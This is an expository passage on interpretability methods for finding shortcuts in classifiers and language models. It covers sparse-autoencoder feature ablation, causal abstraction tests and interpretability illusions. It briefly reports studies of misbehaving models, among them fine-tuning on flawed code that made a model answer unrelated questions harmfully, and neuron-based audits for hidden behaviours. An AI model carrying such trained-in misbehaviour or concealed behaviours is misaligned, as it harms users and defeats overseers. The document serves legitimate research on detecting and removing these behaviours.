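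‖ε‖ + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where ‖ε‖ is the size of the error and λ sets the price of using features. Nobody supplies labels. People work out afterwards what each feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The autoencoder's penalty on feature activity favours short descriptions, which are not always the most useful. Suppose a layer represents "cow" along the direction (1, 0) and "grass" along (0, 1), and a picture produces the activations (3, 4). Describing them with two separate features takes a total activity of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single feature along (0.6, 0.8) reproduces them with an activity of 5. If cows and grass always appeared together in this proportion, training would favour a merged "cow on grass" feature, and nobody could then remove the grass alone. The autoencoder therefore needs data, with or without labels, in which cows and grass vary separately,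 even if they don't in the classifier's own data.

### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a method called SHIFT, which relies on sparse autoencoders, to remove a shortcut from a classifier. They trained the classifier on short professional biographies of only male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so profession and gender fitted the labels equally well. The classifier was a linear layer on top of an unchanged language model, Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million parameters. They had trained autoencoders for the model's layers on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text.

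Marks and colleagues first looked for the features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's loss, −log p(correct label), would change if they set the feature's activity to zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they used the slope of the loss with respect to the feature's activity. If a feature has an activity of 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activity, setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. To improve the estimates, they combined slopes measured at several points between zero and the actual activity. The 67 features with the largest estimated effects formed a circuit.

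The researchers then examined each of the 67 features by looking at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it as irrelevant to profession. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN", short for registered nurse, and they kept it. In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant and ablated them. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the original ambiguous data.

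To check the result, they used a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, the "profession" and "gender" columns give the percentage of biographies on which the output matched each concept. The last column, calculated from these two, covers only male nurses and female professors, the cases where the two concepts give different labels.

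| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Follows profession where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.5 |
| After ablating the 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 84.5 |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 91.1 |
| After ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 93.6 |

When the two concepts disagreed, the original classifier followed gender about three quarters of the time and profession the rest. "Gender" is therefore the better description of what it computed, though an incomplete one. The internal evidence supported this description before anyone consulted the balanced data, since many of the influential features detected gendered names and pronouns.

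The ablation raised profession accuracy by 26.6 points without changing any of the linear layer's weights. Those weights must already have been able to separate the professions fairly well, but the gender features outweighed the evidence about profession. The classifier had therefore learned both concepts to some degree and combined them, which the balanced test alone could not show.

### What the human judge contributes

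In SHIFT, the person who judges the features supplies the information that the ambiguous labels lack. They must understand the intended concept and recognise features that do not belong to it, but they don't need a list of shortcuts to look for. This is an advance on probes and concept activation, which both require someone to name the shortcut first.

The features that Marks and colleagues chose by judgement worked as well as an automatic selection of the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. Both gave a profession accuracy of 88.5%, even though the automatic selection used labels that the researchers did not.

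However, the judges were the researchers who had built the ambiguous set, so they knew that the shortcut was gender. People in the blinded half of Adebayo and colleagues' study did not know the shortcut, and SHIFT has not shown how well a judge without that knowledge would do. Gender is also easy to recognise from words such as "she" and "née". A shortcut in writing style might be as hard to recognise from a list of passages as blur is from a heatmap. Some features would be hard to classify even for someone who understood them perfectly. For instance, a feature for "hospital" is evidence that someone is a nurse, but not part of what being a nurse means.

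The judge also sees only what the autoencoders capture. In this experiment, their errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and the judge would miss a shortcut carried by those errors. Retraining on ambiguous data could then strengthen the shortcut, because it still predicts the labels. That did not happen here, since gender accuracy fell further after retraining. But Marks and colleagues know this only because they had balanced data, which a developer with the original problem would lack. Pythia-70M is also very small by current standards, and a larger model might use far more features than a person could judge.

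### Automating the judge and testing the tool

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model received the five passages that most activated a feature and the five words the feature most promoted, then rated the feature's relation to given concepts from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the model's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model tended to miss connections that people identified.

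Their purpose was to compare autoencoders, so they scored each one by the share of the possible improvement it delivered:

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept − original accuracy).

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders could also improve biased classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B, and that newer autoencoder designs did better than the standard one. They also offer a faster version that selects features using a probe for the shortcut instead of a judge. That version is useful for measuring autoencoder quality, but it no longer tests whether anyone can find an unknown shortcut.

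Two studies in 2025 made researchers more doubtful about sparse autoencoders in general. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that read autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoder probes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features generalised less well to unfamiliar inputs than ordinary linear probes, and the team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

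In both studies, the researchers had labels for the property they wanted to detect. SHIFT is for cases where nobody has labelled the shortcut, so an ordinary probe can't be trained to detect it. The results still count against the idea that autoencoder features generally match the concepts people care about. If the features did match, a probe built from them should have had an advantage when labels were scarce or the inputs unfamiliar.

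*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn substantially different features, even when they differ only in their random starting points. Two judges could therefore examine the same classifier and see different evidence. The paper also reports that about 20% of features never become active in a standard design. It proposes a constraint linking the direction that detects a feature to the direction that reconstructs it, which almost eliminated inactive features and made the learned features more consistent. On the shortcut-removal test derived from SHIFT, the constraint improved results throughout for one small model, but for Gemma 2 2B, standard training did slightly better when the autoencoder used few features per input.

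### Reading the shortcut from changes in the weights

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the shortcut in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, rather than in its features. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and find the direction along which each weight matrix changed most. They then discard that version and fine-tune again from the start, removing the part of each update that lies along these directions. The method requires neither labels for the shortcut nor a description of it.

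There is a mathematical guarantee that the direction belongs to the shortcut, but it depends on three assumptions:

- The shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction on every training example, and only the strength of the push varies.
- The intended task is complex, so its effect is spread over many directions of roughly equal strength.
- The shortcut's push is much stronger than the task's average push, because the model before fine-tuning had no reason to expect the two to go together.

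Let a be the average strength of the shortcut's push, m the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. Apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, the match between the direction found and the true one is at least 1 − 2m/(a√r), where 1 is a perfect match. If the shortcut is ten times as strong as the task and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96. If they are equally strong and the task has four directions, the bound is 0, which guarantees nothing.

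Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly met these conditions. In one test, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to write code with hidden security flaws, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to such questions were harmful. With the new method, none were. The model still wrote flawed code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In another test, they fine-tuned a smaller model on financial advice from a mostly right-leaning set of online posts, which shifted its answers to unrelated political questions to the right. The new method reduced that shift by more than half.

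These were models that generate text, not classifiers, and the cow classifier would probably not meet the third assumption. Cows and grass often appear together in ordinary photographs, so the connection would not be unexpected for a model trained on them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this appropriate because they want to remove only unusual correlations. But the natural correlation is what makes it hard to tell whether a classifier learned "cow" or "grass". A person would also have to interpret the direction to identify the concept.

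### A correlation in the data is not yet a shortcut in the model

A researcher can also search the training data for patterns that predict the labels, then test whether the classifier uses them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps only the patterns that pass statistical tests for predicting a label and pass again on separate data.

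Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. "Never" is an obvious candidate, because the odds of a contradiction in the dataset are 2.86 times as high when the word appears. A classifier trained on that dataset may or may not use it.

To find out, Ravuru and Srivastava first look at examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it. If the classifier still gives the associated label unusually often, a language model rewrites some of the texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the rewrites. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

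BERT and RoBERTa had trained on the same examples, but BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns selected from the sentence pairs and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of its label tenfold.

The gap between correlation and reliance was wider in two sets of film reviews, where the classifiers relied on none of the 13 patterns tested by rewriting. Most of these patterns were words that express an opinion. The rewritten reviews expressed the same opinion in other words, so the classifiers' output hardly changed.

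The patterns can also help repair a classifier. In online comments labelled for toxicity, the search found references to six of eight demographic groups without using any demographic labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to assemble balanced data and retrained only BERT's last layer. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier result that used hand-labelled groups.

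UNMASK finds shortcuts by making more inputs available, without looking at internal features. Its first check needs examples such as camels on grass, and fully ambiguous data contain none. The rewriting could still supply them, but the classifier's outputs on those examples would then help to decide between the concepts, making internal evidence less necessary. The method also covers only patterns that can be expressed in a short piece of code, which excludes many differences of topic and style. One edit may remove several patterns, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of each.

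### Are single neurons readable after all?

SHIFT depends on an autoencoder because Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with the model's individual units, or neurons, and gave up when they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron responded positively to words beginning with a capital letter and negatively to many other words with no apparent theme. Human raters gave the most influential neurons in the biography task an average of 36 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 81.5 for autoencoder features. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to ablate, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%.

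This fitted the prevailing view that many neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

Several studies challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. In the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports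 that 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret when the network has later design improvements but the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that the companion's sparsity figures come from a single model, in which keeping the most active 7.8% of neurons in the relevant parts raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 other open models had to keep to stay within the same limit.

 

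In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone who has to judge features one at a time.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John.

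That makes the neuron easier to understand, but a consistent output is not enough to identify a shortcut. Suppose a neuron in the biography classifier activates on both "RN" and "she", and always adds evidence for "nurse". It would combine the intended feature with the shortcut, so a judge would need to know what activated it on each biography, and ablating it would remove both kinds of evidence.

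The new findings do not directly contradict those of Marks and colleagues, who used a much smaller model and also counted individual numbers from other parts of the network as "neurons". The recent work concerns only the hidden units of one type of layer, and some practical evidence already supports using them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A more direct test for shortcuts would be to repeat the biography experiment with these neurons and a judge who does not know that the shortcut is gender.

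## Does a causal test single out one algorithm?

Ablating a feature shows whether it affects the output, but not how the network combines it with other features. Removing the grass feature would change the output on some pictures whether the classifier computes "cow and grass" or "cow or grass". To tell such rules apart, researchers write down the intermediate steps of a candidate algorithm and test whether the network goes through the same steps. If corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network have the same effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

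### Swapping one step of a computation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested this on a task with four symbols, split into two pairs. The correct answer is "yes" if the symbols match within both pairs or within neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

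In the input A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". In the input D, E, F, F, only the second pair matches, and the answer is again "no". Copying the first pair's result from the second input into the computation for the first gives the algorithm two pairs that don't match, so its answer becomes "yes".

An interchange intervention makes the same change in the network. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, replaces the activations thought to hold the first pair's result in one run with those from the other, and lets the network finish. If those activations hold that result, the network should also output "yes". Neither input produces "yes" by itself, so a "yes" can't simply be the other input's output carried over.

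Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A network can be right on every ordinary input and still score poorly, either because it uses a different algorithm or because the researcher swapped the wrong activations.

### How alignment search works

Individual units often don't correspond to steps of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

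h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. Copying p from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 1) should then give "true". Copying h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". However, the two activations are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". With this method, all the other swaps also give the predicted outputs.

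Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher decides how many coordinates each step of the algorithm should occupy. The search performs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce disagreement. The network's weights do not change. A later version, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

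The search reached 100% accuracy on the four-symbol task, and again with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. For the language model, the candidate algorithm first computed whether one word entails the other. Closer analysis showed that the swapped activations held the identities of the two words separately, not the relation between them. In the four-symbol network, Geiger and colleagues could not break down the result for a pair in this way. A perfect score therefore did not establish what the activations represented.

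### How many algorithms fit a tiny network?

The function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for it checks for "at least one, but not both", which is (A or B) and not (A and B). Another checks for "one without the other", which is (A and not B) or (B and not A).

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | Output: both hold | A and not B | B and not A | Output: either holds |
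|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms give the same output on every row, but they use different intermediate steps and respond differently to swaps. Copying the value of "A or B" from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 0) changes the first algorithm's output to 1. Doing the same with "A and not B" leaves the second algorithm's output at 0. One might therefore expect a network to pass the test for only one of them.

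In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked exhaustively whether a causal test singles out one algorithm. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly, then looked for explanations in two ways.

They first ran each part of the network alone, with everything else removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total. They then started from just two candidate algorithms and searched for mappings from each algorithm to groups of units that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

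As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that used most of the network.

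Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. The number fell as gates were added, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. Training the network to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They counted only circuits, so this result does not show that several algorithms fit.

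The totals also overstate how many different algorithms fit the XOR networks. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56, that passed the swap test. One is "at least one, but not both". Another is not ((A and B) or not (A or B)), which uses the same two conditions with the 0s and 1s reversed and maps onto the same units. The other two add a redundant step, and none of the four is "one without the other".

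They also list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in that network. Many of these differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of inputs that it never receives. Ignoring those differences leaves six interpretations, which differ in where they divide a unit's activations into 0 and 1. One unit, for example, is most active when exactly one input is 1, less active when neither is, and least active when both are. It represents "exactly one" if the cut-off is high and "not both" if it is lower. This ambiguity is real, but the interpretations only had to match activations on ordinary inputs, not pass a swap test.

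The XOR results matter less for the cow classifier than the large counts make it seem. Every algorithm that Méloux and colleagues counted gives the same output on all four binary inputs, so the network computes XOR whichever one is right. Classifying by "cow" and classifying by "grass", however, give different results for a cow on sand. Finding many algorithms that fit XOR therefore does not show that researchers cannot distinguish two concepts that differ on some input.

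### What happens without limits on the mapping

Distributed alignment search only rotates a network's activations, which amounts to assuming that the network represents each step of the algorithm along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five conditions:

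- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
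- The network and the algorithm give the same output on every input under consideration.

The proof builds a mapping that carries out the algorithm itself, in effect by using a lookup table for the results of swaps. Because each layer keeps all the information about the input, the mapping can recode the layer so that every coordinate identifies the whole input, and therefore the value of every step in the algorithm. A swap then mixes coordinates from different inputs, creating a combination that no ordinary input produces. The mapping can assign each new combination to any unused activations, so it chooses ones that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

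Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn such mappings in practice, repeating the four-symbol experiment with reversible neural networks as the mappings. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer. With the non-linear mappings, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer for the two-step algorithm. It exceeded 80% even when the four-symbol network was untrained, with random weights.

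Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. The non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models do not meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the experiment shows that a mapping can supply an ability that the network lacks.

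In another test, the mappings had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. On the four-symbol task, accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one symbol stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the mappings' limited capacity. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs.

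### Restricting the mapping to straight directions

The simplest response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, and some evidence supports this restriction. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose as the model learned the name task, while the most complex mapping was nearly perfect from the start. The linear result seems more informative about the model, but Sutter and colleagues could not find a formal justification for that intuition.

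Researchers could instead report how complex a mapping has to be to reach a given accuracy. In the Pythia model, simpler mappings became sufficient as training went on. Probes raise the same problem, and control tasks and description length help expose those that are too flexible. But no principle determines how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex mapping.

Tests that use linear mappings can also give misleading results. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how a swap can change the output even when the network doesn't use the feature being tested. Suppose one activation in a layer of the cow classifier is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, but no later layer uses it. Another activation in the same layer is 0 for every picture, but raising it to 1 would make the classifier output "cow". The classifier recognises cows without using either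 activation.

A search for a "grass" direction might return one halfway between the two activations, v = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along v changes a picture's activations to

new activations = base + (v·source − v·base)v,

where the base is the picture being altered and the source supplies the replacement. With a camel on sand as the base, at (−1, 0), and a cow on grass as the source, at (1, 0), the difference in brackets is √2. The new activations are (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The swap has raised the second activation from 0 to 1, so the output changes to "cow". A researcher could conclude that the classifier uses grass, when it never does.

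Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In a language model performing the task with names, they used alignment search to find a direction that seemed to carry the position of a name. But earlier work had found that the layer containing this direction contributed almost nothing to the task. The researchers also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did carry the position, and confirmed its role with experiments that went beyond measuring its effect on the output.

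Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom helped develop alignment search, disputed this interpretation in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued in part that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes another of the group's arguments, that a genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap is not misleading just because it uses such directions.

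The second argument is right that an ignored component is not enough to show that a feature is an illusion. In the cow example, stronger evidence is that the second activation never varies between ordinary pictures. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same mathematics allows a different description, in which two pathways both carry the feature and normally cancel each other out, but they consider it unlikely that so many layers contain such pairs. The choice of description makes little difference to which concept the classifier computes, because under either one, changing the ground from sand to grass has no net effect on the output through this layer. The swap shows that someone could use the direction to control the classifier, but it does not show that the classifier relies on grass.

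### When a false algorithm passes

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise even with directions that the network uses. If one direction separates the inputs by some property and another changes the output, a linear mapping can join them into a single apparent feature, even if the network normally uses them for unrelated purposes. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a mapping exists if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, compared with the spread within each group, and the second direction reliably controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

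To test this, they invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows: a masculine subject takes a singular verb, and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a mapping under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the plural or singular verb. The mapping was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, though rotations alone had a weaker effect.

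A more worrying case involved an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, does the same, then replacing that carry with the zero carried in 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts to locate the carry with rotations had failed, but the slightly more flexible mapping succeeded, using a two-dimensional part of the activations. Yet when Sutter and colleagues removed that part, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model was not using that part to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

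The researchers also moved activations around the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. In both false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, the two directions could be aligned. Comparing the two directions is therefore a further check on a high score.

The invented grammar rule is easy to reject without looking inside the model, because the model does not follow it on ordinary sentences. But the carry algorithm gives the right sums, so outputs alone do not rule it out. A false account of a classifier's mechanism would likewise be hardest to catch if it matched every observable output.

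### Accounting for the rest of the network

An explanation of a network usually covers only some of its parts and implies that the others don't matter. Interchange intervention accuracy does not test whether that is true. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that also disturbs the parts left out and counts any resulting change in the output as an error.

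The researchers compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, including a simulated gas and a microprocessor. In six further experiments, they planted specific errors in the explanations. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six errors. The new measure detected all six, but only four when they left out the disturbances. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a valid explanation from an invalid one. If an explanation is wrong on only a small fraction p of inputs, the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

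In the cow classifier, this test could expose a shortcut that no one had specified in advance. If the explanation includes only the animal and is correct, disturbing everything else in that layer should leave the output unchanged. However, the test would miss the shortcut if the activations labelled "animal" also encoded the grass. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not rule out mappings designed just to pass it.

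In the 2025 experiments on XOR by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected in favor of another because it uses one more unit.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict and control a classifier could likewise accept several explanations without settling what it means to implement an algorithm. This is reasonable for the different explanations of XOR, but it does not help to choose between "cow" and "grass", which make different predictions.

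### Combining a cow with sand inside the network

An interchange intervention could test how the cow classifier treats a cow on sand, even though nobody has a picture of one. If a researcher can copy only the animal from a cow on grass into a camel on sand, the network will represent "cow" and "sand" together. Copying only the ground instead produces "camel" with "grass". Together, the two swaps distinguish all four rules that fit the original data.

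| Rule | Output after copying the animal (cow, sand) | Output after copying the ground (camel, grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 |
| Cow and grass | 0 | 0 |
| Cow or grass | 1 | 1 |

The original pictures make it hard for alignment search to find the animal separately from the ground, because they are as ambiguous for the search as for a probe. On those pictures, the algorithms "identify the animal, then output 1 for a cow" and "identify the ground, then output 1 for grass" make the same prediction for every swap. The search would therefore find the same directions for both algorithms and give them the same score, even if it were restricted to rotations.

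The guarantee from the theorem about unrestricted mappings also depends on which inputs are included. A network that correctly classifies the original collection agrees with both rules on it, so if those are the only inputs and the theorem's other conditions hold, a perfect mapping exists for each rule. If the inputs also include cows on sand, the theorem cannot guarantee a perfect mapping for both rules, because the network can agree with "cow" or with "grass" but not both.

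As with the grass probe, a researcher would do better to find the directions using other pictures, here empty landscapes for the ground and animals against a plain studio background for the animal. If the directions were fixed before the swaps, the search couldn't choose them for giving the predicted output. The researcher would still need to check that each swap changed only the animal or only the ground, and that the resulting activations resembled those from real pictures. Otherwise, the output might come from a pathway that no real picture of a cow on sand would activate.

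## Can internals predict what a model will do where the concepts come apart?

Instead of swapping activations, a researcher could study the unmodified network's activations on the original pictures and predict how it would classify a cow on sand. An experimenter can score this kind of prediction in a task where separating inputs (those on which the candidate concepts give different outputs) exist but are withheld from the person making the prediction.

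In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used the internals of hundreds of small networks to predict what the networks would do on inputs where the concepts give different labels. They found that internals can be useful for prediction, sometimes through a feature that works against the behaviour it predicts.

### Two rules for parentheses

The networks labelled strings of parentheses true or false. In a string of n symbols, let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. The counting rule gives "true" when the totals are equal:

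o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule requires this too, and also that closing parentheses never get ahead of opening ones:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every position j from 1 to n.

| String | o(j) − c(j) at each position | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True |
| (() | 1, 2, 1 | False | False |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False |

The string "())(" has two parentheses of each kind, so it passes the counting rule. It fails the nesting rule at the third symbol, where two parentheses have closed and only one has opened.

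Li and colleagues trained their networks only on strings that satisfy both rules or neither. (The strings all had an even length of up to 40, so "(()" illustrates the rules but could not have been in the data.) Strings such as "())(" correspond to the cow on sand. The camel on grass has no counterpart, because every properly nested string also has equal totals.

The 270 networks were transformers, like most current language models, but had only one to three layers and at most about 153,000 parameters. They differed in depth, width, random starting weights, the order of the training data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new ordinary strings. The researchers then gave each network 1,000 separating strings. A network should label all of these true if it counts and all of them false if it checks nesting.

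Sixty-six networks labelled every separating string true, and 61 of these had a single layer. Twenty-eight networks, all with two or three layers, labelled at least 90% of the strings false, but only three labelled them all false. Most of the deeper networks labelled some strings true and others false, so a network said to "follow" the nesting rule often does so on most strings but not all.

Another 18 networks followed neither rule. They labelled a separating string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this test for ordinary strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it is a remnant of early training, which the networks learned to suppress on ordinary strings but not on others. Weight decay tends to remove unneeded machinery, and all 18 networks had one layer and were trained without it. A cow classifier could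 likewise respond to a cow on sand with an old test for brightness, which a researcher choosing between "cow" and "grass" would not have considered.

### Reading the rule from attention

A transformer's attention heads move information between positions in a string. At each position, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that position and earlier ones, and takes more information from the positions with more weight. Li and colleagues looked at the weights from a marker at the end of the string, where the network produces its answer.

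They called a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. Ordinary strings can contain violations. For example, the string "()))" breaks both rules, and its third and fourth positions are violations. If a head gives the four positions weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, it tracks violations on this string, because a threshold of 0.2 separates them from the other positions. It would also track violations if it gave the higher weights to the first two positions instead.

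A head that does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position counts as a nesting head (Li and colleagues call it a hierarchical head). To find one, a researcher must have thought of the nesting rule but doesn't need any separating strings.

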